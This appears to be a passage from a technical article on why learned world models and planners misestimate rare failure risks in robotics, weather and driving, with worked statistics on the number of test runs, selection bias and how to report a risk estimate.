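The same physics ensemble predicted too few records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other. These results are compatible because the studies used different thresholds, grids and reference data, but they show how much a measured tail frequency depends on how the event is defined. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European Centre's operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

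Training data can also understate extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But FGN and GenCast tended to predict peak winds that were too weak, and their ensemble spread was miscalibrated. ERA5, the main training data for both models, also understates peak cyclone winds. Further training on the European Centre's operational analysis did not remove the bias. A forecaster who used these models to estimate the chance of winds exceeding a limit would get too low a figure, however many ensemble members they ran.

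Weather models also have an advantage over most robot models because they learn from four decades of global data, so conditions that are unprecedented in one place may have occurred in another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, which was a *gray swan*, an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. GraphCast predicted it well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of generalization may be possible when a new event resembles past extremes in other regions. The four-legged robot's simulator described earlier had no comparable examples, because the 10,000 rows it learned from included no falls.

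### Robot policies scored inside video models

The Google DeepMind team tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For each combination, they simulated an eight-second episode starting from the real cameras' first images, and people judged whether the robot succeeded. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. An engineer could therefore use the model to choose between policies, but not to read off a failure rate directly.

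Other video models make tasks look too easy. In *MiraBench* (2026), a humanoid robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but the predicted video shows a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeeded. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline world model showed failed grasps as completed tasks. Additional training cut the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also overstated task performance, in a test with only five real runs for each task and policy.

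*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured this bias on 231 failures kept out of training. Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts both future images and how well an attempt will go, rated 71.4% of the failures as successes, and 58.0% of its predicted videos showed success. The researchers' repaired version reduced these figures to 28.1% and 45.0%, but for the 49 failures caused by a tilted wrist, 81.6% of its videos still showed success.

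Missed failures have a different effect on a rare risk than on a common one. If the model shows a fraction $m$ of real failures as successes, and a fraction $f$ of real successes as failures, it reports a failure rate of

$$\hat r=(1-m)\,r+f\,(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the real rate. Take $m=58\%$ from Cosmos Policy's videos and suppose that $f$ is 1%. A policy that really fails half the time then appears to fail 21.5% of the time, so the model is too optimistic. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time appears to fail 1.04% of the time, and almost all of those failures are false alarms. Correcting the estimate requires knowing $f$ to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which would take tens of thousands of successful real runs.

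Most studies summarize agreement by the correlation between predicted and real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, using 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each policy. A high correlation is weak evidence that a model estimates small risks accurately. Suppose four policies have real failure rates of 0.1%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and the model predicts 2%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The correlation exceeds 0.999, but the prediction for the safest policy is 20 times too high. The real trials could not reveal such an error either, because even 90 trials without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3.3%.

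The studies do support using world models to rank policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that simulated rollouts preserved the ranking of policies even though realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that simulated results help rank policies, although predicted success rates do not always match real ones. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states.

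### Generating a rare scene and knowing its frequency

World models can create dangerous scenes that would be hard to stage safely. The Google DeepMind team edited images to add hazards and ran a policy in the simulated scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. The team reproduced these scenarios with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. These tests show that the policy can fail in these ways, but they don't measure how often it would fail in use, because the team chose the scenes for their danger.

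The published evidence on driving is mainly about generating scenes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists policy evaluation among the uses of GAIA-3, a driving world model from the company Wayve. It also describes OmniDreams, which generates a car's sensor images inside a conventional simulator that handles the traffic and physics. In this setup, how often a pedestrian steps into the road depends on the traffic simulation and the choice of scenarios, so more realistic images do not make that frequency more accurate.

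The risk from one kind of scene is a product of two quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{collision per km})=\Pr(\text{scene per km})\times\Pr(\text{collision}\mid\text{scene}).$$

Suppose an engineer generates 1,000 scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car hits the pedestrian in 30 of them. The estimated chance of a collision when this scene occurs is then 3%, provided that the generated speeds and distances match those in real scenes. If the scene occurs between once per 100,000 km and once per 10 million km, the risk lies between one collision per 3.3 million km and one per 333 million km. Generating more scenes would not narrow that range. To do that, the engineer would need traffic records or a traffic model whose frequencies someone has checked.

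Searching for an extreme event gives even less information about its frequency. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's initial conditions that would send it along a track like Hurricane Sandy's. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This method finds one route to the event, but calculating the event's probability would require every route and its likelihood. The splitting method of Lancelin and colleagues also steers simulations toward extremes, but it can estimate their frequency because it keeps a weight for each simulation.

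Adding rare failures to the training data creates a similar problem. In a second experiment, *World Models Dream of Success* combined 1,291 ordinary rollouts with 513 replays that used altered actions, including 262 verified failures. Such data can teach a model what failure looks like, but if an engineer selects episodes because they failed, the training set no longer reflects how often failures happen. Suppose a grasp fails once in 1,000 attempts for reasons that the cameras cannot detect, and the engineer makes failures 50 times more common relative to successes. A model that learns the new data perfectly will predict a failure rate of 4.8% instead of 0.1%. The engineer can correct for this by giving each failure one fiftieth of the weight during training, but only if the original failure rate is known.

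## Checking a risk estimate before acting on it

The error in a risk estimate can come from the Gaussian shape, from redrawing the dynamics at every step, or from the learned model. An engineer can test for these in that order, changing one thing at a time so that errors of opposite sign do not cancel out unnoticed. The first two tests need only computing time, but the third needs real runs, and small risks need more of them than most projects can carry out. A planner that searches for plans with a low estimated risk adds another error, because it tends to pick plans whose estimated risk is too low.

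### Comparing the Gaussian with particles

The engineer first runs particles through the same learned model, with the same starting distribution and policy, and redraws the dynamics at every step because moment matching makes the same simplification. Any difference from the moment-matching estimate beyond sampling error then comes from the Gaussian shape. In a second run, each particle keeps one function or network for its whole rollout, which adds the effect of persistent model errors. The table gives the expected results for four earlier examples with 10,000 particles each.

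| Example | Violations the Gaussian predicts | Particles, dynamics redrawn | Particles, dynamics fixed | Skewness | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking robot, line at 115 cm | 9 | 49 | 49 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Wheel slip, limit at 8 cm | 0.0001 | 98 | 98 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Stable region, after one step | practically 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown offset, long run | 10 | 10 | 1,460 | 0 | 1 |

The unknown offset passes every part of the first comparison, and only the second comparison reveals the problem. In the stable region, the skewness is zero by symmetry, and a coarse histogram would miss the two outer peaks because together they contain only 16 particles.

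Counting violations is the most direct comparison, but it needs many particles. Measuring skewness gives a warning with fewer. With Gaussian data, the standard error of skewness is about $\sqrt{6/N}$, so 2,400 particles are enough to detect a skewness of 0.1. By the Edgeworth correction, that much skewness raises a nominal 5% risk only to about 5.3%, but it raises a nominal 0.1% risk by about half, to 0.15%. Neither comparison can find a branch that no particle entered, and 2,400 particles have only a 21% chance of including a branch with a probability of 1 in 10,000. For risks that small, the engineer has to replace plain counting with importance sampling or splitting.

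Some planners already have the particles needed for the first comparison, so it only requires counting them. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) carry particles through an ensemble of networks, then fit a Gaussian to them at each step because this makes the risk faster to compute. Counting the particles also includes correlations between state variables, which the fitted Gaussian leaves out. The second comparison needs new rollouts because the particles switch between networks from step to step.

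Counting violations separately for each network in an ensemble also helps. Suppose 10,000 particles divided equally among five networks produce 400 violations, all under the same network. The average risk is 4%, but the estimate is 20% if that network is right and almost zero if it is wrong. Collecting more data on the behaviour the networks disagree about would help more than adding particles.

### Comparing predictions with real runs

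An engineer can detect model error only by checking predictions against real runs that were not used in training. For each run, the engineer gives the model the starting state and the policy, then records the predicted probability of exceeding the limit and whether the robot exceeded it. Over many runs, the predicted probabilities should add up to roughly the number of violations. Each run counts as one trial, however many steps it contains, because errors persist from step to step. The runs should use the policy under test or one close to it, because logs from a more cautious policy test the model only in the states that policy reached.

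Few runs reach the real limit, so the engineer should repeat the count at several lower limits. Suppose the learned model represents wheel slip as a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.41 cm. It predicts that, out of 1,000 runs, 89 will pass 2 cm, 20 will pass 3 cm and about 3 will pass 4 cm. The real robot would pass those limits in about 33, 11 and 10 runs. The model overestimates the risk at the first two limits and underestimates it at the third, and the trend suggests that it will underestimate the risk even more at higher limits.

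An average score such as the log-likelihood could hide this kind of error because, like the training losses described earlier, it barely changes when a small probability is wrong. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) likewise concludes that a model's fit to the data is not the main indicator of how well a planner will perform with it.

The table shows how many independent runs it takes to test a claimed risk. The second column uses the $3/N$ rule. The last two columns give the number of runs needed for about an 80% chance of detecting that the true risk is higher than claimed, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

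| Claimed risk | Runs without a violation that support it | Runs to detect a tenfold underestimate | Runs to detect a twofold underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300,000 | 9 million |

A robot that completes one run a minute would need three weeks of continuous operation for 30,000 runs. The same number of two-hour batches in the polymerization reactor would take almost seven years. Any change to the policy means starting the runs again, and a worn tyre or a new floor may too. Refuting a badly wrong claim takes far fewer runs. If an engineer claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 and two violations occur in 3,000 runs, the claim is probably wrong, because two or more would occur only about 4% of the time if it were right.

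Published tests are usually far smaller. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) checks each planned path with 100 simulated executions. A plan with a true risk of 5% would show five or fewer collisions in 62% of such tests, compared with 6% for a plan with a true risk of 10%. The test can therefore detect a doubled risk at this level, but it is almost useless for checking a risk of 0.1%.

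In another experiment, Polymenakos and colleagues trained a simulated swimming robot whose joints had to stay within set angles, and allowed a 10% risk of violation per episode. On average, one episode in ten violated the constraint. This matches the allowance, but with only 100 episodes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%. In a heating problem, the same method had no violations in 50 episodes, which shows only that the average risk was probably below 6%.

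Fitting an extreme-value distribution to near misses can help estimate smaller risks, but only if violations have the same cause as the near misses and the tail keeps its shape up to the limit. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, explain that without assumptions about the distribution, $N$ samples cannot identify a decision with a violation probability below $1/N$. They partly solve this by finding the best decisions at risk levels that the data can support, then extrapolating how those decisions change as the allowed risk shrinks. This can work for resource planning when demand has a regular tail, but it would not account for a wheel slip that is missing from the data.

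### Why the chosen plan looks safer than it is

Suppose 100 candidate plans all have a true risk of 10%, and a planner tests each with 20 particles, the number that Chua and colleagues found sufficient for control. About 12 of the plans will show no violations. The estimates are unbiased and average close to 10% over all 100 plans. But the planner picks one of those 12, so the estimated risk of the plan the robot will carry out is zero.

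The effect is worse when safe plans score worse on the planner's objective. Suppose 90 of the plans pass close to an obstacle and have a 10% risk, while the other ten take a longer route and have a 0.1% risk. About 11 of the risky plans and all or nearly all of the safe ones show no violations. The planner then chooses the best-scoring of these, which is a risky plan.

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. In a 2007 correction to one of the paper's figures, they confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because luck then matters less to the choice. A planner often faces the harder case, where the true values are close, because it compares many slight variations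 of one path. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) adds that using more samples reduces the typical error but does not make the probability of an over-optimistic result vanish.

Chance-constrained planners can underestimate risk when they use the same particles to optimize a plan and estimate its risk. Blackmore, Ono and colleagues (2010) introduced such a method in *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control*. Under this method, a plan can satisfy a 10% risk limit if at most 10% of the particles fail. The approximation becomes exact as the number of particles grows. With 20 particles, however, a plan with a true risk of 20% has a 21% chance of passing even before optimization, and the optimizer can then adjust the path so that fewer of those particular particles fail.

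Deo and Murthy measured the result in a transport problem with 1,000 observations. For every target violation probability below 1%, the optimized decisions exceeded the target by a wide margin. Their true violation probability never went below 1 in 1,000, however strict the target, because a decision with a risk near that level often has no violations in 1,000 observations.

Planners also tend to choose plans whose risk the learned model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a real risk of 1%, and the model multiplies each risk by a random factor whose logarithm is Gaussian, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 3. The plan that looks safest would typically have a predicted risk of about 0.03%, or 35 times too low. Running a million fresh particles through the same model would still give about 0.03%, because the error is in the model.

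Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this *planner overfitting*. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) gives an industrial example. The researchers trained a neural network on data from a chemical reactor run by an ordinary controller, then searched for better settings of the reactor's three valves. The optimized plan changed the valves abruptly, and the predicted trajectory differed greatly from what happened. The paper describes planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, one task was to get a ball into a cup, and the planner often failed by trying to push the ball through the bottom of the cup.

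*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why better prediction may not solve this problem. It defines a model as *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another when the second performs better in the real system. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the available policies include every small variation around some policy. The exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality. The proof concerns expected reward and does not show how large the reversal is or whether a planner would find it. The paper also derives a horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

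How much a stronger optimizer worsens the problem has to be measured. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared planners that steered a simulated robot around hazards using the same learned model. Two sampled action sequences, and a third refined a sampled plan using the model's gradients. The model overestimated reward under every planner, but no more under the gradient-based planner than under the others.

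### Fresh samples, margins and penalties

The simplest remedy for selection on sampling error is to test the chosen plan with new particles. In the example with 100 plans, 20 new particles would show at least one violation 88% of the time. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) derives confidence bounds for this two-stage approach in convex problems.

Selection bias returns if the planner keeps testing plans until one passes the fresh test. If each unsafe plan has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 unsafe plans passes is 51%. The report should state how many plans failed before the chosen one passed. Cannon designs a repeated procedure that accounts for the repeated testing.

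A second remedy is to make the test stricter. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2024) does this with *padding*, a margin that lowers the permitted fraction of violating samples. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a plan's risk is below 5%, a planner with 1,000 particles can allow at most 38 violations, instead of 50. With 20 particles, even zero violations would not show at the same confidence that the risk is below 10%, because that requires at least 29 particles.

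The guarantee for padding assumes that the plan does not depend on the samples, which is false when a planner optimizes against them. Brudermüller and colleagues report that the method still works reliably in simulation and on a real robot arm. A planner can restore a guarantee by giving each candidate plan its own particles and dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. With 100 candidates and a 10% risk limit, each candidate then needs 73 particles without a violation, instead of 29. With a 0.1% limit, each needs about 7,600 instead of 3,000. The number per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but every candidate still needs its own full set of particles.

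Fresh samples and padding correct only for sampling error. A physical margin, such as extra distance from obstacles, can also absorb some model error. Younger tested margins from 0 to 0.5 metres with 30 episodes per setting. On a task with eight hazards, the widest margin reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%, but the reward fell to about a third of its peak. On a more crowded task, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced the share from 37% to 13%, but at 0.5 metres the share rose to 43%. At that margin, the planner found no feasible plan nearby on 26% of steps, and it had no fallback. A margin therefore needs testing on the task itself, and the planner needs a safe action for when no plan satisfies the margin.

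A third remedy is to penalize plans for entering states where the networks in an ensemble disagree. The planner then minimizes

$$\text{cost}+\lambda\sum_t d(x_t,u_t),$$

where $d$ measures the disagreement about the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *COPlanner* (2023) uses such a penalty when generating simulated experience for training a policy, and rewards uncertainty when exploring the real environment to improve the model. A related approach keeps plans near familiar behaviour. In *Back on Track* (2026), the planner samples actions around those of an existing policy, because implausible actions lead to prediction errors that the optimizer can exploit.

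These penalties are only as good as the measure of uncertainty they use. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, and an optimizer can find the places where they do. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concludes that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation. Staying near the data also gives up improvements outside the model's coverage, as *SAFER* (2026) notes. A penalty changes which plan the planner chooses but does not make the risk estimate more accurate. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note in their survey that meeting a constraint inside the model does not show that the model correctly predicted the real value of the quantity being limited.

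The most direct way to fix model errors that a planner exploits is to collect data from the states its plans visit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine it can mean running the plan whose safety is in doubt. An engineer can start with lower speeds or soft obstacles, but the results then cover only those conditions.

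Monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors during the run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses live observations to estimate the model's current prediction error and adjusts its safety assessment accordingly. In Younger's experiments with a nonzero margin, a violation soon followed 3% of the steps where the plan broke the safety constraint in the model, compared with 0.04% of the steps where the plan satisfied it. Most violations came after the plan had broken the constraint in the model, so a backup controller triggered by that warning might have prevented some of them.

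### What to report

"The risk is 0.1%" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the estimate. A fuller report for the warehouse robot might read: "The path risk is 0.12% over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, based on 12 violations among 10,000 particles. We drew the particles after choosing the plan and used the same sampled function throughout each rollout. The 95% interval for sampling error is 0.06% to 0.21%. Nine of the 600 recorded transitions lie within 20 cm of the line. The robot has completed 300 real runs without a violation, which is evidence that the risk is below 1%."

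The fewer transitions the data contains near the limit, the more the estimate depends on extrapolation. If there are none, the predicted violations come mainly from the kernel or from how the network extrapolates, and a narrow interval for sampling error can be misleading.

In the table, $N$ is the number of rollouts or runs. Every risk estimate should also come with its horizon, whether it applies to a single step or the whole path, and the amount of data near the limit.

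| Method | Risk levels it can support | Cost | What else to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization, sigma points or moment matching | About 5% per step or more, if particles agree | Often milliseconds per plan | Propagation method, rule for combining steps, result of the particle comparison |
| Particles with fixed dynamics in each rollout | About $100/N$ for a 10% relative error; $3/N$ as an upper limit | $N$ rollouts, or seconds for 100,000 with a fast model | Particle count, violations, number of networks or functions, whether the particles are fresh |
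| Importance sampling or splitting | 1 in 100,000 or lower, for the failure modes it reaches | Hundreds to tens of thousands of rollouts, plus a good proposal or score | Proposal or score, effective sample size, failure modes found |
| Extreme-value fit | Somewhat below $1/N$, if near misses and violations share a cause | $N$ ordinary rollouts or real runs | Threshold, number of near misses, interval for the shape parameter |
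| Cantelli's inequality | Any level, if the mean and variance are correct | Little computing, but a margin of 31.6 standard deviations at 0.1% | How the engineer obtained the mean and variance |
| Gaussian process regions or tubes | The level in the proof, if its assumptions hold; experiments have tested about 10% | Heavy computing and often wide margins | Kernel, assumed bounds, whether the engineer calculated or chose the multiplier |
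| Conformal regions | $1/(N+1)$ or more, averaged over similar situations | $N$ test runs | Number of test runs, how they differ from the planned run |
| Neural world model | Policy rankings; failure rates only where real runs confirm them | Many passes through a large network | Sampling settings, missed failures, false alarms |
| Real runs | $3/N$ as an upper limit if there are no violations | $N$ runs, with possible damage | Policy version, number of machines, test conditions |
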